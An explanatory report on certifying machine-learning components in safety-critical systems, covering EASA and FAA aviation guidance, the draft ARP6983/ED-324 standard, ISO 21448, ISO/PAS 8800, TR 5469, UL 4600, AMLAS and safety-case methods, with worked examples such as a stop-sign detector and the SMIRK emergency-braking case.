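Suppose the camera system is wrong on 100 of 50,000 test images, an observed error rate of 0.2 percent. For 99 percent confidence, δ is 0.01 and the added allowance is √(4.605 ÷ 100,000), or about 0.68 percentage points, so the true error rate is at most 0.88 percent. An exact binomial calculation gives a tighter limit of about 0.25 percent. If the model had made no errors, the exact limit would still be about one error in 11,000 images.

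These limits hold only if images in service come from the same mix of conditions as the test images. If the sun was low in 1,000 of the 50,000 test images, and 40 of the 100 errors occurred in those images, the error rate was 4 percent in low sun and about 0.12 percent otherwise. An operator who flies mostly in the early morning and evening might meet low sun half the time. The expected error rate would then be about 2.1 percent, about eight times the limit of 0.25 percent, even though the limit was calculated correctly.

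Engineers can calculate a separate limit for low sun, which here would be about 5.7 percent. They can do this only for conditions they have recorded and tested, so leaving a condition out of the operating domain also weakens the bound.

The formula also treats every image as an independent sample, but consecutive video frames are nearly identical. If the 50,000 images came equally from 50 flights, the safest approach would be to count them as 50 samples, which would raise the allowance from 0.68 to 21 percentage points. Reporting only the number of images can therefore make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

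### Keeping the model the same on the aircraft's hardware

Developers train a model in software designed for research and large computers. To run it on an aircraft, they fix the weights, remove the parts used only in training and convert the rest to a suitable format. They may also optimise the model for the aircraft's smaller computer. They then develop the executable version under the usual standards for software and hardware. EASA notes that those standards do not account for some features of graphics processors, such as the complex ways their parts can interfere with one another.

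Conversion can change the model's answers even if nobody alters a weight. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0 because the computer rounds away the 1, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. A network performs thousands or millions of such operations, and a compiler may rearrange them. The aircraft's computer may also store numbers less precisely or use a different approximation for functions such as exponentials.

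Semantics preservation means that the model on the aircraft keeps the properties that engineers verified in the trained model. It does not always require identical answers. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to calculate how much difference is acceptable. Suppose a model that estimates the distance to another aircraft may be wrong by no more than 100 metres on any test image, and the trained version is never wrong by more than 80. If the aircraft's version always stays within 20 metres of the trained version on those images, its error cannot exceed 100 metres. If the trained version's largest error were already 100 metres, there would be no margin and the aircraft's version would have to match it exactly.

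When a model that chooses between categories gives its top two nearly equal scores, a tiny numerical difference can change its answer, for example from "aircraft" to "bird". Engineers therefore also need to know how many test images produce such close scores.

Valot and colleagues, who work at Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, describe exact replication as the strictest of four levels:

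- The description gives the model's mathematical operations.
- It also fixes the number formats and what happens when a result is too large for them.
- It also fixes the order of every elementary operation and the approximations used.
- It also fixes how the hardware carries out and rounds each operation, so that the outputs match exactly.

To show exact replication, engineers specify all of these details, run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results bit by bit. The comparison proves agreement only for those inputs. Engineers can expect agreement on other inputs because both versions use the same operations and rounding rules.

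Engineers could instead reproduce the inner workings of the training software, but that is expensive and applies to only one version of the software. They could also repeat all the verification on the aircraft's hardware. Valot and colleagues use a separate model description, in the widely used ONNX format, to connect the trained model to the version that runs on the aircraft. In several industrial examples, they found that the converted models could keep the required properties even when they used less precise numbers or ran on an embedded computer.

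A perfect copy of the trained model reproduces its mistakes. The aircraft's camera may also differ from the one that recorded the data, so EASA expects engineers to test the model again after connecting it to the actual sensors.

### Why the draft industry standard stops at level C

The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is turning this process into a standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The draft covers supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on examples with known answers. It applies only if training ends before the model enters service. It covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems, but not information security or human factors.

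The draft applies to a "machine learning constituent", defined as one or more models, together with the data processing they need, that engineers assure as a single entity. A constituent can contain several pieces of software and hardware, or be a small part of one piece. This clear boundary lets engineers use the new methods inside the constituent and the existing standards outside it.

A team must still do a functional hazard assessment, and it cannot use the draft standard if the function needs more than level C, which rules out functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The committee says the limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. EASA set the same limit for aircraft in Issue 02, because there was little operating experience and developers had no accepted way to meet some of the hardest objectives. It also did not allow designers, for the time being,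 to use redundancy to lower the level of parts inside a constituent.

Technical results so far support the limit. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that developers have shown machine learning can fit within conventional assurance up to level C in selected applications, such as recognising runway signs. Above that level, ordinary verification methods are not enough.

But stopping at level C mainly limits the harm if the process fails. It is not evidence that the process makes models reliable enough for level C, where the target is one failure in 100,000 flight hours. A camera takes thousands of images an hour, so a test like the one above, with a limit of one error in 11,000 images, is far too weak to demonstrate that rate. Other parts of the system have to prevent most individual errors from becoming failures.

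For air traffic systems, the draft standard goes up to software assurance level 2, the second strictest, but under Issue 02 EASA would initially accept nothing stricter than level 3. A developer could therefore meet the standard at level 2, and EASA would still not accept the application.

Publication has been slow. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication that June. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Examples of its use are due in June 2027, along with a study of what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects regulators to recognise the standard as a means of compliance, which would let developers use it to show that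 they meet the coming European rules.

### EASA's levels of AI and its proposed rules

The draft standard's limits depend on how much harm a failure could do. EASA also classifies AI into four levels by how much authority people give it, and Issue 02 divides most of these levels further.

| Level | What the AI does | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with the AI |
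| 1A | Improves the information a person receives | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2A | Cooperates by carrying out actions towards the person's goal | Oversees the AI and can override it |
| 2B | Collaborates with the person towards a shared goal | Oversees the AI and can override it |
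| 3A | Makes and carries out decisions | Monitors from a distance and can step in |
| 3B | Makes and carries out decisions | Takes no part |

The AI level largely determines the human-factors work, but developers also have to establish the assurance level, because a function with a low AI level can still be dangerous. For example, a level 1 system that only advises a pilot could contribute to a crash if it gave convincing but wrong advice at a critical moment.

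EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They contain detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that learn from data. It applies to AI that assists people (level 1) or works with them (level 2).

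The rules are not yet in force. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Until the rules are final, companies must agree their methods with EASA project by project. EASA said in 2023 that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that existing rules do not cover.

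EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) said the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 systems.

In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and receives rewards for good results. This makes several steps of the W harder. The model's actions determine much of the data it learns from, and engineers may not have a correct answer for each situation to test it against. A mistake in the reward or the simulator can also teach the model behaviour the engineers didn't intend.

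Symbolic AI draws conclusions from stored facts and rules. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* includes expert systems and reasoning engines in this group. Engineers can read the rules, but they still have to check that the rules are correct and complete and that the system does not combine them in harmful ways.

The main difficulty at level 3 is that nobody may be present to correct a mistake. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft's opening chapters, describes two alternatives to continuous human monitoring. A remote operator could step in when the system raises an alert, or a separate automated system could supervise it. The first option depends on the AI, or something monitoring it, detecting a problem in time, and the second requires assurance of the supervising system too.

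The blog also describes a proposal to lower the required assurance level by one step if an AI system makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to catastrophic failures. The proposal takes some account of the argument that delaying a useful safety system can lead to deaths, but the developer would first have to show the overall benefit, which would raise much the same difficulties with data and testing.

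### The FAA's approach and the search for a first approval

The FAA's 2024 roadmap is less detailed than EASA's concept paper. It sets out principles rather than listing objectives for each stage of training. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. It also calls for starting gradually with lower-risk uses and relying on industry standards where possible.

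The two authorities' approaches overlap in practice. The FAA worked with Daedalean on a neural network that guides small aircraft to a runway, and published a report on the project in 2022. They ran flight tests and examined whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the FAA's aims. Both authorities also take part in the committee writing the industry standard.

The best-known candidate for a first approval is PilotEye, a camera system from Daedalean and the avionics company Avidyne that detects other aircraft. Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021, with EASA assessing the system at the same time, according to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*. The companies sought approval at level C. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported that they expected approval by early 2025.

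Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In on First AI System Certifications* that EASA might issue its first approvals within 12 months, for a system that warns of runway overruns and then for one that detects traffic. Neither authority appears to have publicly announced since then that it has approved PilotEye or a learned overrun warning. In November 2025, Werner and colleagues wrote that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems.

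## How road-vehicle and machinery standards treat a model's errors

The draft aviation standard excludes trained models from functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The road-vehicle standards set no comparable limit, and carmakers already use trained models in functions whose failure can kill people, such as automatic emergency braking (AEB). The standards require carmakers to look for the conditions in which a model makes errors, reduce the risk and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

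### Why a camera system that misses a pedestrian need not be broken

Suppose a car with AEB approaches a pedestrian in a dark coat standing against a low sun. The network doesn't detect the pedestrian, perhaps because few of its training images looked like this one. A mechanic checking the car afterwards would find nothing to repair, because the camera was working normally and the software ran without an error.

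ISO 26262 assumes that a function is safe as long as it works as intended. ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO (2022) calls the weakness behind such a hazard a functional insufficiency. This may be a gap in the specification, such as leaving out uncommon road signs, or a performance limit, such as a camera's range.

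A functional insufficiency leads to danger only when a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, a car's automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle on a motorway and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle. Engineers can improve the network or stop the car from relying on it where the condition occurs.

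Sometimes harm requires several conditions at once. ISO describes a motorway assistant that steers while the driver supervises, with a second camera to check that the driver is paying attention. An accident happens only if something makes the car steer wrongly, the driver is not watching, and something such as dark glasses prevents the second camera from detecting this. Carmakers therefore have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, including inattention.

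### Shrinking the hazardous areas

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them.

| | Known to the engineers | Unknown to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| Hazardous | Area 2 | Area 3 |

The aim is to make Areas 2 and 3 small enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. If engineers know that the car fails to detect pedestrians when the sun is low behind them, they can add a radar, restrict the function or hand control back to the driver. A change that works moves the scenario from Area 2 to Area 1.

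Area 3 is harder because engineers cannot write tests for scenarios they haven't thought of. They drive long distances on roads and in simulation, partly to find such scenarios by chance. Each discovery moves a scenario from Area 3 to Area 2, which lengthens the list of known problems but doesn't make the car more dangerous.

Engineers cannot measure Area 3 directly. If a team finds 20 new triggering conditions in the first 10,000 hours of driving and two in the next 10,000, it has probably met most of the common ones, but there could still be many that occur once in a million hours.

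Retraining a model can also make a hazardous area grow again. ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that training data added to reduce one risk can affect how the model handles others. In conventional software, engineers usually design safeguards so that they can check each one separately. But retraining a network to handle low sun might make it worse at night. A night scenario would then move from Area 1 back to Area 2, or to Area 3 if nobody repeated the night tests.

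### The ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. Hazard analysis stays outside it. Engineers analyse hazards for the whole vehicle under the two older standards, and then pass safety requirements to the team developing the AI. That team's work has five main parts:

1. **Requirements.** The team turns the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements on the AI. Each must trace to a vehicle requirement, an assumption or critical scenario, or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. If the AI meets a requirement only in some conditions, the team must tell the engineers responsible for the vehicle.
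2. **Data.** The team analyses how gaps or errors in the data could violate a safety requirement, and writes data requirements to prevent or reduce them.
3. **Design measures.** The team justifies its choice of AI technology and decides what else the design needs, such as a second sensor or a check on the output. It must also argue that these measures are effective in combination.
4. **Verification and validation.** Every test of an AI component needs a criterion for passing. The team tests the component alone and as part of the AI system, and then confirms that the system meets its safety requirements in the vehicle.
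5. **Assurance argument.** The team explains why all this evidence shows that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Engineers repeat these steps as they find problems, and the lifecycle continues with monitoring after release.

### From a vehicle's risk target to a limit on missed signs

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies this lifecycle to a network that detects road signs for a self-driving vehicle. The British standards body BSI published the example, which covers one pass through the lifecycle. Most of the example's requirements concern stop signs.

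A safety analysis of the vehicle first sets the number of stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing by the number of stop signs it should meet in that distance gives the permitted chance of missing any one sign. Hawkins does not give figures for this step. If a carmaker accepted one missed sign in 100,000 miles, and the car met 50 signs per 1,000 miles, the calculation would be:

0.01 misses ÷ 50 signs = 0.0002, or one sign in 5,000

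The camera photographs each sign many times as the car approaches. Engineers therefore decide how many detections the car needs before it acts, and how far away they must happen for it to stop without braking hard. From these considerations, Hawkins derives three safety requirements:

- The network must detect a stop sign on the car's planned path in 95 percent of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.
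- Where there is no stop sign, the network must correctly report none in more than 99 percent of frames.
- The AI system must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second requirement limits needless stops, but it is weak on its own. At 10 frames a second, an error rate of 1 percent would produce 360 false stop-sign detections an hour, so other software has to reject nearly all of them.

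### Why missed frames come in runs

A 5 percent miss rate seems far from one missed sign in 5,000, but the car has several chances to see each sign. Suppose it overlooks a sign only if the network misses it in three critical frames in a row. If the misses were independent, the chance would be:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one sign in 8,000

That would meet the target. But errors with a lasting cause, such as a branch across the sign, persist from frame to frame, because at 10 frames a second and 30 mph the car moves only about 1.3 metres between them. If a miss in one frame made a miss in the next 90 percent likely, the chance would be:

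0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0405, or about one sign in 25

That is about 200 times the limit, although the network detects the sign in 95 percent of frames overall. Hawkins notes that the car gets several chances to detect each sign, but does not discuss how errors in successive frames are related. A carmaker would need to test complete approaches to many signs and count the signs that the car missed, because a test set of unrelated photographs cannot show how often the car misses a sign on every frame of an approach.

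### Training and testing the stop-sign detector

Hawkins next combines the three safety requirements into a single measure, mean average precision (mAP), and requires a score of at least 0.90. The measure reflects how many real signs the network finds and how many of its detections are correct. A detection counts as correct only if the network's box overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

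A single score makes networks easy to compare, but it can hide a safety problem. A network that found 90 percent of stop signs with no false detections, and never found the rest, would score about 0.90. It would pass the limit for mean average precision (mAP) but fail the requirement to detect signs in 95 percent of frames. Hawkins recognises that engineers must justify the 0.90 limit against all three safety requirements. For position, the proposed check is that any box too inaccurate for the mAP limit would also break the 1.2-metre limit. Safety depends on the reverse, that every box accurate enough for the mAP limit is also within 1.2 metres.

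The network must reach 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Five data requirements follow from this:

| Requirement | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Images represent those from the vehicle's camera | Compared the two cameras' performance and image resolution |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Removed irrelevant signs from images taken in Germany |
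| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained the labellers and checked random samples |
| Every type of sign has the same number of images | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer speed-limit images |
| The images represent every viable combination of conditions | Added synthetic images, because too few showed heavy rain |

The collection had about 52,000 images and 43 classes of sign. Removing German signs left images relevant to Britain, but the collection still lacked British signs that Germany does not use. Comparing the cameras would also not reveal that German signs usually stand on the right of the road and British ones on the left. Merging the wildlife warnings balanced the classes, but a network trained this way cannot tell those warnings apart.

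The team set aside 20 percent of each class for internal tests. It started from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, trained many versions and kept those that met the requirements. It then chose the version with the best balance between missed signs and false detections.

People who had not helped develop the network prepared a separate set of verification images, which included extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen network kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. Hawkins wants the network to be at least as good as a competent driver at spotting stop signs in fog, but the reported test compares it with the 0.90 limit, not with drivers. The example also does not convert the haze setting into metres of visibility. Hawkins suggests engineers could restrict the system to fog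 below a certain thickness, but the car would then need a reliable way to tell when the fog was too thick.

### Technology classes for machinery and other industries

TR 5469 is general guidance for industries that use functional safety standards, including machinery. It combines usage levels, from A1 (automated safety decisions) to D (isolated from the safety function), with three technology classes. The classes depend on how well engineers can show that the AI has the properties safety requires.

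- **Class I:** existing functional safety standards are enough. An example is a simple linear formula whose weights engineers have set by hand. A formula with learned weights can also qualify if engineers can analyse and verify them. The evidence is the same as for conventional software.
- **Class II:** existing standards cover part of the work, and engineers can identify other methods for the rest. ISO/IEC's example is a deep network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images. The additional evidence includes how the team specified and labelled the data. For lane markings, for instance, two people might label every image independently and a third might repeat a random 10 percent.
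- **Class III:** no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. ISO/IEC name no product in this class, but a general-purpose model that decides whether a worker is clear of a press would be a likely candidate. Its manufacturer could not inspect all the training data or list everything the model might do.

There is no accepted way to assure a Class III model at levels A1 to C. At level D, existing standards are sufficient for any class, because the evidence concerns the separation between the AI and the safety function. Models must finish learning during development, except at level D, where they may continue to learn in service.

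One product can contain components of more than one class. The code library that runs a neural network can be Class I because engineers can review it in the usual way, while the network itself is Class II or III.

ISO/IEC also describe a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. A network uses camera images to estimate how far away everything is, and conventional software stops the motor if something is too close. The network is level A1 and Class II, while existing standards cover the other software. Engineers still have to relate the network's performance to standards for safety sensors such as light curtains. They can test a light curtain with a rod of a set thickness, because the curtain reacts to anything that blocks its beams. The network might detect the rod but miss a leg in dark trousers. ISO/IEC therefore suggest measuring errors in single pixels, whole images, sequences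 of images and the full data set.

The line between classes II and III is partly a matter of opinion. ISO/IEC put the pedestrian network in Class II because methods exist for each property it needs, such as robustness and the ability to handle new images. The example does not show that those methods make the network safe enough, so an assessor who doubted them could reasonably put it in Class III.

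### The successor to TR 5469

TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no mandatory requirements. Its planned successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. ISO/IEC first planned a single document but dropped that project on 6 May 2024 in favour of the three parts. According to BSI, specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together.

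TS 22440 does not yet make anything mandatory, and ISO/IEC do not appear to have published any of its three parts. The comment period for a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body DIN, lists requirements on risk factors, processes, methods and system architectures in the scope of Part 1. These will apply to AI inside a safety function, conventional safeguards around AI, and AI used to design safety functions. Companies that adopt Part 1 will have to use it with existing functional safety standards such as IEC 61508, which it will not replace. Like other technical specifications, Part 1 will be voluntary unless a contract, regulator or law requires it.

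### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

ISO 21448 calls for an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is reasonable, and a validation target, which engineers use to show that they have met the criterion. The criterion might be one accident per so many kilometres, based on traffic statistics, and the target might be a certain number of hours of driving without dangerous behaviour. The standard does not fix either number. It defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", which gives engineers little help in choosing the numbers.

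TR 5469 refers to several established principles that can lead to different decisions. Suppose a braking system would prevent 100 deaths a year and cause five by braking when it should not. It would pass a test of positive risk balance, which compares total harm with and without the system. Another principle requires a risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. If an inexpensive sensor could prevent three of the five deaths, the carmaker would have to fit it.

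Because carmakers can choose their own criterion, two of them can follow the same standard and accept different levels of risk. Each also has a commercial interest in choosing a target it can meet. ISO explains in ISO/PAS 8800 that AI has too many uses, and is changing too quickly, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The document therefore focuses on helping each project build its own safety argument. ISO has already marked the specification for revision.

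That is a good reason not to prescribe a type of network or training method, which could soon be out of date, but a weaker reason to leave the tolerable rate of harm open. A pedestrian's risk of death matters equally whether the car uses a neural network or conventional software, and aviation applies its one-in-a-billion target to catastrophic failures of many different technologies. A single number for all vehicle functions would still be difficult to set because driving conditions and existing accident rates differ between countries, so ISO lets validation targets vary with the market and the driving scenario.

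### When a data set is complete enough

Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for each of the 43 classes would take 74,304 images, more than the 52,000 in the collection. Some combinations may be impossible, and Hawkins requires only "viable" ones, but somebody still has to decide which are viable. A single image of a combination would also be little evidence that the network can handle that combination.

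ISO/IEC accept that checking every combination of conditions is probably unrealistic. For functions with moderate safety requirements, they suggest covering every pair of values, such as heavy rain with a damaged sign. Hawkins's six conditions have only 183 pairs, and one image can cover 15 of them. For more demanding functions, engineers can require every group of three values, depending on how severe the harm could be.

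A data set that covers every pair of conditions can still miss the combinations that matter most. It could include fog with a hidden sign, fog with low light, and a hidden sign in low light, but no image with all three, the combination that Hawkins's verification team added on the advice of experts. Covering every group of three would include it, but would still leave out problems that need four conditions, or a condition that nobody listed.

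## How a safety case is built and tested

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Engineers need the argument because a good test score alone does not show that a vehicle is safe. They also have to explain how the score relates to the hazard and why the tests resemble the road. The assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800, a specific form of safety case, does this for AI in cars. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

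### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car detects pedestrians within 80 metres". Evidence establishes facts that bear on the claim, such as a test result or an inspection record. An argument, which Lee and colleagues describe as a rule, is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A 94 percent score on test images supports a claim about real roads only if the images resemble what the camera will see there, so the argument has to justify assuming that they do.

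A claim also has a context, such as daylight driving on country roads, and may not hold outside it. An assumption is something the engineers rely on without proving it in the safety case, for example that the car's brakes work. If an assumption is false, every claim that depends on it loses its support.

Engineers usually draw the case as a diagram. The claims-arguments-evidence form, or CAE, uses one kind of box for each of its three parts. Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, has more symbols:

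| GSN element | Shape | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The way engineers break a goal into smaller goals |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The conditions or definitions that apply |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement accepted without proof |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for choosing a goal or strategy |

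A tidy GSN diagram can still contain a bad argument. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that GSN gives little guidance on whether evidence is sufficient, and that engineers sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without a person supervising them. The developer must write a safety case for the whole vehicle and have an independent assessor check it. The case has to cover:

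- the hazards, and how much risk the developer accepts;
- the operating domain, and what the vehicle does when it leaves it;
- perception and other automated functions, including training data;
- passengers, pedestrians, maintenance workers and people who misuse the vehicle;
- software, hardware, networks, development tools and bought-in parts;
- testing and simulation;
- maintenance, updates and the rest of the vehicle's life.

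The standard contains long lists of items to consider under these headings. Some are mandatory, and a developer may leave out others if it gives a reason. The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show, once the system is in service, that a claim was wrong. For example, if the case includes a claim that the car misses fewer than one stop sign in 5,000, engineers can count the signs it misses on the road.

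Like ISO 21448, UL 4600 leaves the developer to choose its own safety target. It does not set a required number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. The assessor has to judge whether the developer has justified its choice of target.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's AMLAS method is narrower than UL 4600. It covers only the machine-learning component, and mainly models that finish learning before release. As Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, each stage ends with a standard argument in GSN that engineers fill in for their own product. (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, offer similar patterns for cars that follow instructions in ordinary language.)

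*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) system that runs only in a driving simulator.

| AMLAS stage | What engineers must show | What the SMIRK team did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which vehicle safety requirements the component must meet, and where | Identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for something else |
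| 2. Requirements | The model's requirements are measurable and keep the original intent | Set limits on misses, false detections and position errors, then inspected them formally |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Simulated 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures and 100 with shapes such as cones |
| 4. Learning | The type of model and its training are suitable, and it passes internal tests | Trained a network on three of the figures and tested it on two others |
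| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that did not influence training | Had engineers from another company test it on the last three figures |
| 6. Deployment | The model still meets its requirements inside the full system | Ran 38 scenarios in the simulator, then repeated them with small random changes |

The method starts from the vehicle's safety requirements and assumes they are correct. If the hazard analysis overlooked people lying in the road, for instance, a team could complete all six stages without noticing the omission. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want the safety case for the whole vehicle to justify that assumption.

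### From SMIRK's top claim to its test results

SMIRK's radar detects objects ahead. If it predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, part of what the team calls a safety cage, rejects images that do not resemble the training data, so that the car does not brake for a cone. The operating domain is limited to a country road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

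This is one branch of the published argument, with the original labels and simplified wording:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal G1.1 | The pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements in the operating domain |
| Assumption A1.1 | Those requirements are correct |
| Strategy S2.1 | Turn them into measurable requirements for the model |
| Goal G2.2 | The component identifies pedestrians when the radar predicts a collision within four seconds |
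| Goal G2.5 | The model meets its performance requirements |
| Strategy S5.1 | Demonstrate this by testing |
| Goal G5.4 | The test results show that the model meets the requirements |
| Goal G5.5 | The verification data are good enough for this purpose |
| Goal G5.6 | The test platform represents the one used in operation |
| Solution | The verification results |

The verification set had 208,884 images, of which 158,066 were within 80 metres. The main results were:

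| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK's network alone produced too many false detections. Adding a safety cage, designed to reject unfamiliar objects, fixed that but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 involved male pedestrians. The only man in the verification set was a construction worker, and the training data contained no construction workers, so the cage often rejected him as unfamiliar. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so a single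 such error can prevent the car from braking at all.

In the last row of the table, the complete system had two or more misses in 2.3 percent of five-image sequences. Borg and colleagues compared this with a limit of 3 percent and reported a pass. But the system fails the written requirement, which is for at least 99 percent of sequences to have no more than one miss, so that at most 1 percent can have two or more.

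In the full simulation, the car braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a person started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and had barely slowed when it hit them. Both runs counted as passes because the test was whether the car braked. That is a reasonable test of the recognition component, but it doesn't show that the car avoids collisions.

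Goals G5.5 and G5.6 are the hardest to extend beyond the simulator. Apart from moving clouds, the scenery hardly varied, and all the pedestrians had the same radar signature. Borg and colleagues acknowledge these limits and state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### Looking for reasons a claim may be false

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a stricter approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They ask engineers to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the argument for it, and to record how they dealt with each one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as SMIRK's 2.3 percent result. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim that may still be true. For example, SMIRK's images lack variety, so the tests can't show that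 the network works well on real roads, even if it does.

Engineers can resolve a defeater by changing the design, adding evidence or narrowing the claim. Otherwise they must openly accept it as a remaining risk. The aim is indefeasible confidence, which Chen and colleagues describe as a state in which no credible new information would overturn the safety judgement.

The arguments should also be as close to deductive as possible, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. Each step may do one of five things: make a claim more specific, replace it with an equivalent one, split it up, support it with a calculation or attach evidence. Side claims justify the step. For example, if engineers split "the car detects all pedestrians" into claims about men, women and children, they need a side claim that the data for each group cover everyone in it. This side claim would have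 drawn attention to the construction worker.

Indefeasibility is a demanding standard and hard to check, because engineers can show that they have answered every defeater on their list but not that the list is complete. Chen and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way of breaking down a case to ensure it covers every relevant concern.

### Can engineers calculate their confidence?

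It is tempting to give each claim a probability and multiply. Suppose the top claim needs 20 smaller claims to be true, and the engineers are 95 percent confident in each:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36 percent

Another team that split the same top claim into only five parts, with the same confidence in each, would get 77 percent. Its less detailed case would look about twice as good for the same car.

The calculation also assumes that the doubts are unrelated. If all 20 come from one question, such as whether the simulator is realistic, the claims are true or false together and overall confidence is 95 percent. If no two claims can be false at once, one of them is certain to be false and overall confidence is zero. With the same 20 estimates, overall confidence could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 95 percent.

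Multiplying probabilities can also make a case look too strong. If three tests each have a 10 percent chance of passing an unsafe car, multiplying gives a one in a thousand chance that all three pass it. But if the tests share a simulator that leaves out a hazard, the actual chance could be close to 10 percent.

Another approach is to count defeaters. Goodenough and colleagues proposed writing confidence as a "Baconian probability", where 9|10 means engineers have resolved nine of ten defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that this does not define how much confidence increases with each resolved defeater. The remaining defeater might be trivial or fatal, and a team could improve its score by adding defeaters that are easy to resolve.

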